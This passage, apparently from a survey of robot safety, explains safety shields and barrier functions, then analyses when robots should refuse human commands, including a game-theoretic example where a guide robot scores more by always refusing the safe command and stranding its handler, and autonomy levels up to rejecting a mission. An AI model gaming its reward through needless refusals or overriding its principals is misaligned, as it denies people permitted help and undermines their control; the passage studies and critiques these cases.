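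Exact reachable sets are generally impossible to compute, so the shield encloses them in slightly larger capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. The shield therefore sometimes rejects a harmless movement, but it does not miss a possible collision as long as its assumptions hold.

If the capsules of the arm and the worker never overlap at the same time, the movement passes. If they do overlap, the shield checks whether the contact would be free or clamped. It assumes clamping unless the hand cannot reach the table in time, the gap between arm and table is wider than the hand, or every part of the arm is moving away from the table. The shield makes similar checks for a hand caught between two sections of the arm. In cases such as one hand lying on top of the other, it treats the two as a single thicker body part.

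The last check compares the kinetic energy the arm would have at the moment of possible contact with a threshold that depends on the body part, the type of contact and the shape of the tool. For a tool with an edge, the threshold for a hand is 0.375 joules if the hand is free and 0.02 joules if it is clamped. At a point where the arm's effective mass is 4.3 kg, as in one of the experiments, those energies correspond to speeds of about 0.42 and 0.10 metres per second. The arm may move faster than this if it would slow down enough before the hand could reach it.

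If the whole movement passes the check, the arm takes the intended step and the next cycle begins. If any part fails, the arm follows the failsafe path from the last movement that passed.

### Why one verified step leads to another

SARA shield keeps the arm safe indefinitely, even though it checks only a fraction of a second ahead. The proof, by induction, is that the robot starts out safe and that if it is safe before a cycle, it is still safe afterward.

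An arm that starts at rest has a verified braking path at the start of every cycle. It has one in the first cycle because it is already stopped. In each cycle, if the new movement passes the check, the arm takes one step, and the rest of the movement is a verified braking path from its new position. If the new movement fails, the arm continues along the old braking path, which is still safe because the earlier check allowed for everything the worker could do until the arm stopped. Either way, the arm begins the next cycle with a verified braking path.

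This argument holds whatever the planner proposes. Nonsensical proposals can make the arm stop constantly, but they cannot make it move unsafely.

### How well SARA shield worked

Thumm and colleagues first measured how much work the shield lets a robot do. Six volunteers each did five jobs at a table, such as stacking blocks and tightening screws, while a motion-tracking system recorded them and the robot arm stood still. The researchers then simulated how much of its pick-and-place routine the arm would have completed under several safety methods, compared with having no protection.

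| Safety method | Share of the routine completed (blunt tool) |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever anyone is within 1.17 m | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment that still avoids contact | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% |
| Limit speed by effective mass, assuming the person stands still | 83.4% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamped | 82.3% |
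| SARA shield | 92.6% |

The first method did badly partly because the volunteers were working right beside the arm the whole time. The comparison with the third method is more informative because both methods use reachable sets, but only one allows contact. Allowing gentle contact raised the share from 59% to 93%.

The benefit of telling free contacts from clamped ones is less clear. For a blunt tool, Thumm and colleagues list the same thresholds for both, so the distinction should have made no difference, yet the table shows a gain of ten percentage points. For sharp tools, where the thresholds differ, the gain was about the same.

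The recordings could not show how people behave around a moving arm, so the researchers also tested the shield on a real arm. The arm completed 93.7% of its routine with the shield, compared with 55.9% with the method that avoids all contact.

They then tested whether the arm stayed within its limits. It struck a force-measuring device set up to imitate five body parts, using four tool shapes and five blows for each combination, and never exceeded a force limit. It also struck a pendulum about 145 times and never transferred more energy than the shield allowed. In the force test, the researchers entered the body part's position by hand, so that test did not measure how reliably the system detects people.

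Tests of this size could not have established safety without the proof. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* gives the rule of thumb that if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. For 145 blows that is about 2%, which is far too high for a machine that works beside people all day.

The shield limits the first peak of force but does not free a hand that remains trapped, so Thumm and colleagues added a separate reaction that begins within a tenth of a second after a force sensor detects contact.

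### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* describes safety with a single number, h, which is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The robot must always obey the condition

dh/dt ≥ −α h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it must fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, h can never drop below h₀e^(−αt), where h₀ is its starting value, so a robot that starts out safe remains safe.

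Suppose that a robot is moving straight towards someone who is standing still, and must stay at least 0.5 metres away. If d is the distance between them, then h = d − 0.5. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed v, so dh/dt = −v, and the condition becomes

v ≤ α (d − 0.5)

Suppose α is 1 per second and the planner keeps commanding 1 metre per second. At a distance of 3 metres the limit is 2.5 metres per second, so the command goes through unchanged. The filter begins to intervene at 1.5 metres. It allows 0.5 metres per second at 1 metre and 0.1 metres per second at 0.6 metres. The robot keeps slowing as it approaches the half-metre line and never crosses it.

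If the person is also walking towards the robot, their speed must be subtracted from the robot's speed limit. At a distance of 1 metre, a person approaching at 0.3 metres per second reduces the robot's limit from 0.5 to 0.2. A person approaching at 1.6 reduces it to minus 1.1, so the robot has to back away at 1.1 metres per second.

In this example the filter has only one number to adjust. A real arm has several joints and often several barriers to respect at once, so the filter solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle:

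choose the command u that minimises ‖u − u_proposed‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α h

The filter picks the command closest to the proposed one that still satisfies the condition. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tested this on a remotely controlled humanoid. The operator was using it to move paper cups to a basket, and the researchers had put a small box in the way. In all four attempts, the filter altered the operator's commands just enough for the hand to miss the box.

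A larger α lets the robot keep its speed until it is closer to the person, but it must then brake harder. With α at 5 instead of 1, the robot in the example could keep its full speed until it was 0.7 metres away, but it would then have to brake at 5 metres per second squared. The robot in the first example of this section can manage only about 3.3. When the condition requires more than the motors can deliver, the optimisation has no solution. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, therefore lists a fallback for this case among the requirements of any such filter.

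Another approach, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, takes the motors' limits into account from the start. For every possible state, it calculates how close the robot would come to failure if it did its best to avoid failing from then on. Wang and colleagues explain that this yields the largest possible set of safe states, so the robot isn't restricted unnecessarily, but that the classical calculation is practical only for systems with few variables. Their example is a car described by five variables. An arm with seven joints needs 14, a position and a speed for each joint. SARA shield avoids the problem by checking one braking path instead of every possible escape.

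### A barrier function tested near people

In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) applied the method to speed and separation monitoring. They hung a UR10e, a common industrial arm, from the ceiling and tracked a person with a camera and a radar. Their h is the smallest distance they predict between the person and the robot if the robot starts an emergency stop now, minus a 25-centimetre buffer.

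A simulation of just over four hours of pick-and-place work compared two barrier-function controllers with a conventional monitor, using the same recordings of human movement for all three. The conventional monitor kept stopping the robot, which completed only 41 laps. One barrier-function controller was free to swerve around the person. It completed 994 laps, but missed 37% of its target points and intruded on the operator's workspace. The other could slow down but had to stay close to its planned path. It completed 789 laps and missed 7% of its targets.

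Some of this improvement comes from a more optimistic assumption about people. The conventional monitor assumes that the person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. The barrier function uses the person's measured speed and acceleration and assumes that the acceleration will stay constant, so it predicts that someone standing still will not move. With the reaction time and braking that Parma and colleagues used, an arm moving at 1 metre per second would then have to begin stopping about 0.6 metres from the person. If the person might set off towards it at 1.6 metres per second, it would have to begin stopping at almost 1.5 metres.

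On the real arm, h did sometimes become negative when the person moved in quickly. Usually the arm was already backing away, but sometimes it was still moving towards the person because it could not reverse fast enough. Parma and colleagues conclude that their method mathematically guarantees safety, but the guarantee fails when a person moves in ways that the model does not predict, as happened in these episodes. The researchers suggest a larger buffer, which would reduce productivity somewhat.

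The computer also has to finish each optimisation in time. Parma and colleagues allowed 2 milliseconds, and the computer missed that limit in 0.0004% of cycles, or about once every eight minutes at 500 cycles a second. The arm then repeats its previous command, which is probably harmless for 2 milliseconds, but the proof does not cover this.

### When the assumptions fail

Both methods prove that the robot is safe, given assumptions about its sensors, the people around it, its body and its ability to stop.

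Thumm and colleagues assume that the system can measure a person's position with a limited error and a limited delay. The filter can easily allow for a known delay by adding a margin around every body part, 16 centimetres for a tenth of a second. The assumption fails if the sensor misses the person or if the data are older than expected. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* gives the example of a robot that confirms that a corridor is clear and sets off after someone has stepped into it. The review also describes a camera whose mount has shifted after a knock, so that obstacles seem further from the robot's path than they are. If the planner and the filter both rely on that camera, both accept the same bad route. A separate filter therefore needs at least one sensor that would not fail in the same way.

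Even good measurements arrive at intervals. *Can I join you?* (2026) uses a barrier-function filter to steer robots around a group, and the filter treats a remotely operated robot as motionless between updates. The paper therefore describes the filter as an intervention rather than a guarantee against collisions.

Ordinary cameras would be cheaper than the motion-tracking system that Thumm and colleagues used, but their errors are harder to bound. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) gives SARA shield a camera-based prediction of the person's pose. It replaces the person's reachable set with a region from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to size a region so that it contains the true position with a chosen probability. The shield's guarantee about people is therefore probabilistic, and it holds only while people behave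 much as they did in the calibration data.

SARA shield's limit on human speed is also open to question. Its calculations use a maximum approach speed of 1.6 metres per second for every body part, but the standard cited for this limit uses 2 metres per second for a reaching hand. During a 0.4-second stop, a hand moving at that speed would travel 16 centimetres further than the shield allows for.

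The energy check counts only the robot's movement, because Thumm and colleagues assume that people do not move into a painful contact. A hand that swings at 1.6 metres per second into a motionless 10 kg robot arm would meet a force of about 330 newtons under the collision model in the previous section, which is above ISO's limit of 280 newtons. Zanella and colleagues ask how a stationary robot could remain safe when someone runs into it. Software can do little in that case, but padding would help.

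The filter also needs an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings. An unexpectedly heavy load or a worn brake makes the real stopping distance longer than the calculated one. SARA shield needs a map of every surface against which the arm could trap someone. If a worker parks a trolley beside the arm and the map doesn't include it, the arm can clamp a person against the trolley where the shield's calculations assume the person is free to move away. The designer also has to decide which body parts are at risk. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) checked a factory robot against SARA's thresholds and found its peak energy of 0.295 joules safe for hands, arms and chests. The check left out heads, for which the threshold is 0.11 joules. To meet that threshold, the robot would have to slow to about 43% of its normal speed instead of 70%.

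Finally, the induction argument needs a safe state that the robot can always reach. For an arm bolted to a table, that state is standing still. A humanoid that has to keep its balance, or a guide robot in the middle of a road, may have no such state.

### How a filter handles a bad decision

A safety filter applies the same check to every proposed action, including one that disobeys a command. According to *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026), the filter's safety guarantee holds for any decision-maker, provided the robot starts from a state the filter has certified. The filter therefore limits the harm from a mistaken refusal or override, just as it does from a mistaken command.

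Suppose a guide robot mistakes a shadow for a car and decides to pull its handler back. The filter cannot correct the mistake, but it holds the pull to the same limits on force and speed as any other movement. If those limits are low enough, the handler will feel an unnecessary tug but won't fall. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering* describes a filter that becomes more conservative as its confidence in the decision-maker falls, leaving a larger margin for stopping.

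Refusals get less scrutiny than overrides. A filter that counts standing still as safe will always approve a refusal to move, even in the middle of a road. It would need a model of the traffic and a safer fallback than stopping to block that refusal.

Other harmful decisions involve no dangerous movement. A household robot might hand a kitchen knife to a four-year-old, moving slowly, stopping at arm's length and holding out the handle. SARA shield could treat the blade as a sharp edge and keep the arm's energy very low, but the danger begins when the robot lets go. The filter works with positions, speeds and energies, which are the same for a knife as for a spoon.

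Some researchers are designing safety filters that also use information about what objects are. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) cites a filter for robot arms whose rules depend on the meaning of objects in a map prepared beforehand. The paper's own system is a remotely operated humanoid that finds obstacles with an onboard camera. The operator selects the object the robot is supposed to touch, and the filter stops treating that object as an obstacle but still enforces its other limits.

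An engineer could add a rule against giving knives to children in much the same way. But someone would have to think of the rule in advance, and the proof would hold only when the robot correctly recognised both the knife and the child. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* recommends that designers record which hazards the filter handles, which the robot must refer to a person, and which fall outside what they have validated. For hazards the filter does not handle, the robot's only protection against a harmful command is a decision not to follow it.

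## When should a robot refuse a command?

A blind handler at a kerb wants to reach a pharmacy across the street, hears traffic running parallel to the crossing, and tells a guide robot "forward". But a car is about to turn across their path. A safety filter that models only the robot and its handler would let the command through, so the robot has to judge whether to obey.

### Testing a single command

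Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, list five conditions that must hold before a robot accepts a command. At the crossing they come out as follows:

| Test | Question | Answer at the kerb |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Do I know how to do this? | Yes, the robot knows how to cross a road |
| Capacity | Am I physically able to do it? | Yes, its legs and battery are working |
| Timing | Can I do it now, given my other goals? | Yes, it has nothing more urgent to do |
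| Social role | Does my role oblige me to do it for this person? | Yes, the speaker is its handler |
| Permissibility | Does it violate any norm? | Yes, the handler could get hurt |

The command fails only the permissibility test, so the robot should stay at the kerb and say that a car is turning. Ackerman points out in *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* that giving a reason lets the person supply information that might satisfy the failed test.

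Briggs and Scheutz write the tests of role and permissibility as one logical rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

A robot adopts a goal if its role obliges it to pursue that goal and nothing permits it to decline. It may decline, for example, if pursuing the goal could harm anyone, including the robot itself.

In one demonstration, a Nao, a small humanoid robot, stood near the edge of a table. When a person told it to walk forward, it refused, explaining that its sonar detected no support ahead. The person repeated the command, and the robot objected that it was unsafe. Then the person promised to catch it. The robot accepted this as an exception to its rule about edges and walked forward at the next command.

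The robot in this demonstration was protecting itself. Ackerman notes that this reverses the order of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, in which obedience ranks above a robot's own survival. Briggs and Scheutz present the demonstration as a proof of concept. It involved a single hazard that the programmers had described in advance.

A guide robot could not use the rule as written, because "could possibly harm" sets no minimum risk. Crossing even a quiet road could possibly harm the handler, so the rule would always let the robot refuse to cross. The only way around the rule is an exception, and the Nao made one because of a promise it could not check. A handler who says "it's clear, I can hear it" may be right, but the robot needs some way to decide how much to trust that judgment.

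Scheutz acknowledges one difficulty in Scientific American's *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"*, which is that the same command can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. A ball thrown out of a window may land harmlessly in the yard, or it may land in a busy street and make a driver swerve. The robot needs a good deal of background knowledge to tell these cases apart.

Checking every command takes time. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* suggests that a robot deliberate only when triggered, for example by a low battery or a command that interrupts another task. A guide robot would have to treat every kerb as a trigger.

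### From the command to the plan behind it

The five-step model of Mirsky and Stone starts from what the handler is trying to do. The robot at the kerb would go through it like this:

1. **Global objectives.** The robot has standing aims, above all keeping the handler safe.
2. **Local objectives.** It works out what the handler wants now, which is to reach the pharmacy.
3. **Plan recognition.** It works out how the handler means to get there. There may be another crossing nearby, so the robot has to recognise that the handler intends to use this one.
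4. **Consistency check.** It compares the plan with its objectives and finds that walking forward now conflicts with the handler's safety.
5. **Mediation.** It decides what to do about the conflict. It could wait for the car to pass, or lead the handler to the other crossing.

A robot using the five tests would also have kept the handler on the kerb. The five steps add the second option in mediation, which lets a robot that knows about the pharmacy offer another way to reach it. Mirsky and Stone also want the robot to try explaining or asking before it disobeys, and propose to measure how often this resolves the conflict. Mediation includes choosing how forcefully to intervene, since a handler drifting towards the edge of the pavement needs a different response from one about to step in front of a car.

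Mirsky gives a case in which the two models would make a robot act differently. The handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing the handler cannot safely use. A robot that tests commands one at a time has no reason to object until they reach the crossing, while one that has recognised the plan can propose a different route before the turn.

This foresight depends on guessing the person's plan correctly, and plan recognition is the hardest of the steps. Mirsky and Stone wrote in 2021 that existing methods worked in closed, predefined environments and still had to be extended to open ones. They also wrote that the robot should be "certain enough" of its objectives before it overrides a command, but did not specify how certain.

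### How far disobedience can go

Mirsky adapts the scale used for self-driving cars to describe how much an artificial agent may decide for itself, and asks what intelligent disobedience would mean at each level.

| Level | Example of an agent | What disobedience means |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | A factory arm repeating fixed motions | Nothing deliberate, though a fault may look like disobedience |
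| 1, support | A grammar checker that suggests corrections | Helping unasked, while the user keeps the decision |
| 2, occasional autonomy | A robot vacuum cleaner | Ignoring a command, as when it refuses to drive on towards a small animal |
| 3, limited autonomy | A surgical robot that stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if something goes wrong | Taking control from the person for a limited time |
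| 4, full autonomy under constraints | A warehouse robot inside a fence | Breaking a constraint, as when it leaves the fence to carry explosives away from a fire |
| 5, full autonomy | A system that runs a farm without supervision | Rejecting its mission |

A guide dog that stays at the kerb is at level 2, refusal, and one that pulls its handler around an obstacle is at level 3, override. At levels 4 and 5, the robot breaks limits or abandons a purpose that its designers gave it, rather than disobeying the person beside it. This is much harder to defend as a form of help.

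The boundary between levels 1 and 2 is unclear. Mirsky's definition of level 1 leaves the decision with the user, but one of the paper's level 1 examples is a grammar checker that changes a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction. That example belongs at a higher level by the paper's own definitions.

Most of Mirsky's examples at level 3 come from navigation, including vehicles on land, under water and in the air. Navigation has clear goals, well-defined rules and sensors that give immediate feedback. In surgery and education, the goals are less clear, the rules are less well defined and the feedback is less immediate, so a robot is more likely to disobey by mistake and the mistake is harder to notice.

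### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, by Benedikt Hornig and Reuth Mirsky, treats the handler and the guide as players in a game. The handler, called the *leader*, proposes an action. The guide, called the *follower*, either obeys, and the action happens, or disobeys, and the pair stays where it is. The game ends when the leader reaches the goal or gets hurt.

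An action can reach the goal, harm the leader, or do neither. The follower can tell all three apart. The leader recognises an action that reaches the goal but cannot tell a harmful action from a harmless one that merely leads somewhere else. The payoffs are:

| What happens | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| The follower obeys a command that reaches the goal | +1 | 0 |
| The follower obeys a harmless command that does not | 0 | 0 |
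| The follower obeys a harmful command | −1 | −1 |
| The follower blocks a harmful command | 0 | +1 |
| The follower blocks a harmless command | 0 | −1 |

Only the version of the game that Hornig and Mirsky wrote for training software agents penalizes the follower for obeying a harmful command, but the penalty is consistent with the other versions.

With a single step to play, if some action reaches the goal, the leader proposes it and the follower obeys. The leader then gets 1 and the follower gets 0. If no action reaches the goal, the follower blocks harmful commands and obeys harmless ones, and the leader gets 0 either way. The paper contradicts itself about harmless commands that do not reach the goal. According to one sentence, the follower disobeys them, but according to the formula beside it, the follower obeys. The formula is correct, because the follower loses a point by blocking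 a harmless command and loses nothing by obeying it.

When a task has many steps, the robot can earn points repeatedly. Hornig and Mirsky define a *safety trap* as a set of states from which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads back into the set. For example, a car park might have a one-way entrance gate and a motorway slip road as its only exit. The handler keeps looking for a way out, and the robot earns a point each time it blocks the slip road.

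Hornig and Mirsky conclude that such traps do not matter if the goal can be reached from the start. The leader can keep proposing the action that reaches the goal, and the follower eventually complies because it loses a point each time it refuses. Hornig and Mirsky argue by working backwards from the goal that sensible players always reach it in a finite number of steps.

A small example casts doubt on this. Suppose the handler is at a kerb and wants to reach a pharmacy. The handler can say "forward", which leads into traffic; "right", which leads into an open trench; or "left", which leads to a signalled crossing. From that crossing, "forward" reaches the pharmacy. None of the three commands reaches the pharmacy directly from the kerb, so the handler cannot tell them apart and picks one at random each time.

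A well-behaved robot blocks "forward" and "right" and obeys "left". It blocks two commands on average before the handler happens to say "left", so it earns an average of 2 points. The handler then gets to the pharmacy and earns 1 point.

But the robot can do better by always refusing "left". Each refusal loses it 1 point but keeps it at the kerb, where it can expect to earn 2 more before the handler says "left" again. The robot therefore gains an average of 1 point for every three commands, and the pair never leaves the kerb. The leader's pressure works at the signalled crossing, where the handler recognises the right command and can insist on it, but at the kerb the handler doesn't know which command to insist on.

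This happens because the robot earns a point for each harm it blocks, so it scores more in a dangerous place than in a safe one. Without that point, and with both penalties kept, the well-behaved robot scores 0 and no other strategy scores more. The pair could still get trapped, because walking through the one-way gate is harmless in itself and the robot would obey. Hornig and Mirsky count it as an advantage that the follower need not know the goal, but a robot that doesn't know the goal cannot see that the car park is a dead end. The robot could use plan recognition to infer the goal.

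The game also leaves out much of what makes a real crossing difficult. The follower never makes a perception error, such as mistaking a shadow for a car. The street never changes, so a refusal leaves the pair as safe as before. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge both simplifications. Less obviously, the game also assumes that a command that reaches the goal is never harmful and that the leader always recognises such a command. At a real kerb, a dangerous command is often one that the handler believes will reach the goal.

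### How sure does the robot have to be?

A robot that can make mistakes needs a threshold. Let p be the probability that the command is harmful, H the harm if the robot obeys a harmful command, and C the cost if it refuses a harmless one. Then

expected cost of obeying = p × H

expected cost of refusing = (1 − p) × C

The robot should refuse when obeying has the higher expected cost, that is, when p × H > (1 − p) × C. Solving for p gives

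refuse when p > C / (C + H)

Suppose that a needless refusal at the kerb makes the handler miss one gap in the traffic. If being hit by a car is 1,000 times as bad as that delay, the threshold for refusing is a 1 in 1,001 chance of a collision, so the robot should refuse even if it estimates the chance at 0.1%. If the hazard is a loose paving stone and a stumble is only four times as bad as the delay, the threshold is 20%.

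A low threshold produces many false alarms. When the robot refuses at a probability just above 0.1%, it is wrong about 999 times in 1,000. Each of those refusals is reasonable by itself, but after many of them the handler may learn to push past the robot, even when a car is really coming. C, the harm done by a needless refusal, should therefore include the loss of the handler's trust. If that raises C from 1 to 10, the threshold rises to about 1%.

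Refusing can also injure someone. If there is a probability r that the refusal itself causes an injury of severity S, whether or not the command was harmful, the expected cost of refusing rises by r × S and the rule becomes

refuse when p > (C + r × S) / (C + H)

Accounting for the risk of stopping makes little difference on the kerb. If stopping has a 0.1% chance of making the handler stumble, and the resulting injury is rated at 200, the threshold for refusing rises from 0.10% to 0.12%. In the middle of the road, where stopping might carry a 10% chance of being hit by another car, the threshold rises to about 10%. If the expected harm from stopping (r × S) is at least as large as the harm from obeying a harmful command (H), the robot should never refuse, however sure it is that the command is harmful, and it needs a safer action than stopping.

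A robot has to estimate the quantities in the formula, and an error in p matters most when the threshold is low. If the threshold is 0.1%, a robot that estimates a risk of 0.05% when the true risk is 0.5% will walk its handler into the road at five times the threshold.

### Asking as a third option

A robot that is unsure can sometimes ask. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, describes a program that decides whether a robot controlled by a language model should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. It derives its thresholds from a table of costs. For an instruction that is either clear or unsafe, the costs are:

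| Action | If the instruction is clear | If it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 0 |

Asking about an unsafe instruction carries some risk because a person who insists may persuade the robot to carry it out. If the robot could only execute or refuse, the formula above would set the threshold for refusing at 4/24, or about 17%. When it can also ask, the expected cost of asking is 1 + p. Executing has a lower expected cost than asking only if 20p < 1 + p, or p is below 1/19 (about 5%). Refusing has a lower expected cost than asking only if 4(1 − p) < 1 + p, or p is above 60%. Between about 5% and 60%, the robot should ask.

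Other designs set such limits by hand. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) combines several risk scores into a weighted total. In its example, an instruction to go to something that isn't on the robot's map scores 0.9 out of 1 for that risk but only 0.36 overall, so based on the total, the robot would only ask for clarification. The paper therefore adds separate limits for individual risks. Derner's approach has the advantage of adjusting its thresholds automatically when the seriousness of an error changes.

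Derner estimates the probabilities by having a language model classify each instruction ten times and then rate its ambiguity, feasibility and risk. A statistical model fitted on 432 household instructions combines the answers. Derner tested this with three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. In 852 decisions about unsafe instructions across the six set-ups, the program refused 849 times and asked three times. It never executed an unsafe instruction, even after a scripted reply in which the person confirmed the command.

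When simply asked to choose between the three actions, the model executed only one unsafe instruction in 852, so the test does not show that Derner's method is safer. Derner's method did have a lower total penalty for errors, 0.28 per household instruction instead of 0.83, but it executed 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the simple prompt. A version that relied on the ten votes alone executed none of the clear instructions in two of the six set-ups, because even a unanimous vote left more doubt than the strict threshold allowed.

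All of this took place in text, without a robot, and Derner chose the costs. A robot joined to a person may also not have time to ask. A guide robot that stops to ask "are you sure?" is in effect refusing until the person answers, and in the middle of the road, asking is as dangerous as refusing.

Asking for clarification seems to help when there is time for it. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, built a simulation in which a robot receives safe and risky commands from simulated people. When the robot could no longer ask for clarification or propose an alternative, the share of risky commands that ended in harm rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. Its decisions about when to refuse also became much less accurate.

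In the simulation, a robot could also reduce harm by refusing more commands. When a robot followed a simple rule and refused any command above a fixed risk, 26% of risky commands ended in harm, compared with 70% when a robot always obeyed. A trained robot reduced this to 0.5%, but it refused almost twice as often as the robot following the simple rule, and 78% of its refusals were justified, compared with 91%. When the researchers changed the simulated people and added noise, robots trained in the same way refused even more often, and about 10% of risky commands ended in harm.

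Kuzmenko and Shvai also asked 54 people, most of them aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine, to rate written scenes in which someone gives a robot a risky order. On a seven-point scale, their trust averaged 2.8 for a robot that obeyed and 6.2 for one that refused and offered a safer alternative. But every order in the study was clearly dangerous, so the ratings don't show how people react to a mistaken refusal, which is C in the formula.

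### The case for obeying

Some of the best arguments for obedience concern what the robot doesn't know. It may have misunderstood what the person wants, or the person may know something that the robot cannot sense. In another demonstration by Briggs and Scheutz's group, which Ackerman describes, a person told the robot to walk into an obstacle that the person knew wasn't solid. Guide dog handlers who urge their dogs along a crowded subway platform rely on the same sort of knowledge.

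A robot can treat a command from someone who knows the situation as evidence that the command is safe. Mayol-Cuevas, for example, imagines a smart drill that stops short of a pipe. Suppose hitting a pipe is 20 times as bad as stopping needlessly. The drill should then refuse if the chance of hitting a pipe is above 1/21, or about 5%. Its floor plan suggests a 10% chance of a pipe behind this spot, so it would refuse based on the plan alone.

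But the person holding it may be the plumber who laid the pipes. Say that the plumber would choose to drill here 90% of the time if there were no pipe, and 20% of the time, through carelessness, if there were. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a pipe, given that the plumber has chosen this spot:

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 2.4%

This probability is below the threshold, so the drill should obey. But suppose the user is a tenant who doesn't know where the pipes are and would drill here 90% of the time whether or not there was a pipe. Then the command provides no information about the pipe, so the probability that there is one stays at 10%, and the drill should refuse.

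The same reasoning explains why the kerb is a good case for disobedience. A blind handler who cannot hear a quiet electric car would say "forward" whether or not the car was there. The robot therefore has no reason to defer to the handler about whether a car is coming, although it might well defer about which street the pharmacy is in.

People may also choose to take a risk they fully understand. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* argues that when a command endangers only the person who gives it, that person should be able to contest the refusal, whereas nearby workers have not agreed to any risk. The paper's example, a surgeon who wants to use a risky technique that the robot has refused, doesn't quite fit because the patient bears the risk. In terms of the formula, respecting someone's choices means letting them set C and H for risks that fall on them alone. Whether they may also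 force a robot that still refuses depends on who has final authority.

Mirsky wants robots to disobey more, but would start only where the robot and the person share the same objectives, the robot's freedom to act has clear limits, and its designers keep ultimate control. Many everyday commands don't meet the condition of shared objectives, though a guide robot at a kerb comes close, since hardly any handler wants to walk in front of a car.

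### A bag in a care home

The ICRA Roboethics Challenge, held in 2023 in connection with a major robotics conference, invited researchers to work on such a case. Entrants first wrote an ethical policy for a home robot that fetches objects, and participants could then try to program one of the policies in a hackathon. Open Roboethics reports that an earlier edition received five entries, up from one the year before.

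*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) applies the five-step model to an imagined resident named Mohammed. He has breathing problems and depression, and he misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks the robot to help him relax and to fetch a bag, which may contain cigarettes, from another room.

The robot's global objective is the residents' physical and mental health, and its local objective is to help Mohammed relax. To work out what he plans to do, it offers him chewing gum that is already in the room. When he insists on the bag, it concludes that he wants to smoke. In the consistency check, the robot finds that smoking could worsen his breathing and a refusal could worsen his depression. In mediation, it declines, gives a reason, and suggests meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse. If a visitor made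 the same request, the robot would refuse more plainly.

Paster and colleagues did not build this robot but proposed testing it in a simulation, and then in a video game in which one person plays the resident and another the robot. They also list weaknesses in their proposal. The model does not specify which ethical values the robot should follow or what it should do when several people want different things. It assumes that Mohammed puts his health first, when he might prefer to smoke. The model also includes only three ways for him to relax, so when he turns down the gum, the robot infers that he wants cigarettes, although the bag might contain a phone.

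The threshold for refusing makes the last problem worse. At the kerb, a delay matters far less than a collision, so a small suspicion justifies a refusal. Here, one more cigarette does modest harm, and keeping a man from his own bag is also a real harm. If the two are equally bad, the robot should refuse only if it thinks he is more likely than not to be after cigarettes. His insistence is weak evidence of that, because he would insist just as much if he wanted his phone.

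There is also more time to intervene, because the car reaches the crossing in seconds, while Mohammed still has to open the bag, find a lighter and start smoking. A nurse could speak to him at any point. The robot could ask what he wants from the bag, or bring it and tell the staff, though telling them would raise the question of his privacy.

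## How should control be shared when robot and person are physically joined?

A home robot can refuse to fetch a bag by staying where it is, but an exoskeleton remains attached to its wearer's leg even when it calculates a different next step from the one the wearer intends. Both are then about to move the same leg. When contact is continuous, a force far below ISO's limits can steer a person somewhere they did not intend to go.

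Force and energy flow both ways when a robot and a person are in continuous contact. *Therapist-Exoskeleton-Patient Interaction for Gait Therapy* (2025) found that patients with one weakened leg supplied 58% of the torque with their own muscles as the weaker knee swung forward, and the exoskeleton supplied the rest. Guide robots also have to allow for effort from both sides. The robot in *Force-Compliance MPC and Robot-User CBFs for Interactive Navigation and User-Robot Safety* lets its user push on it at any time, because blind people prefer to set a guide dog's speed and direction themselves.

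*Shared control* is any arrangement in which the commands of a person and a robot together determine one movement. When the two are physically joined, the person feels any disagreement as a push and may push back. The robot therefore has to distinguish a command from a stumble, and also recognise when the person is reacting to its own last push.

### Averaging two commands

The simplest way to share control is to take a weighted average, which engineers call blending:

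u = (1 − α) × u_human + α × u_robot

Here u is the command sent to the motors, and α, between 0 and 1, is the robot's share. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) treats switching, where either the person or the robot has full control, as the special case in which α is always 0 or 1.

Blending the person's and the robot's commands works well when they roughly agree. If a wheelchair user steers 10 degrees left and the planner calculates 14, an equal blend gives 12, which is close to both.

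But suppose a handler and a guide robot are walking at 1 metre per second towards a post 2 metres ahead. The handler steers left at half a metre per second, and the robot steers right at the same speed. Either command alone would take them 1 metre to the side by the time they reach the post. With α at 0.5, the commands cancel out and the pair walks into the post.

Changing α doesn't help much. The pair reaches the post (2α − 1) metres to the right of where it started. If they need to move 0.6 metres to either side to get past, they hit the post for any α between 0.2 and 0.8. A safety filter after the blend could stop them in time, but they would then stand in front of the post until they agreed.

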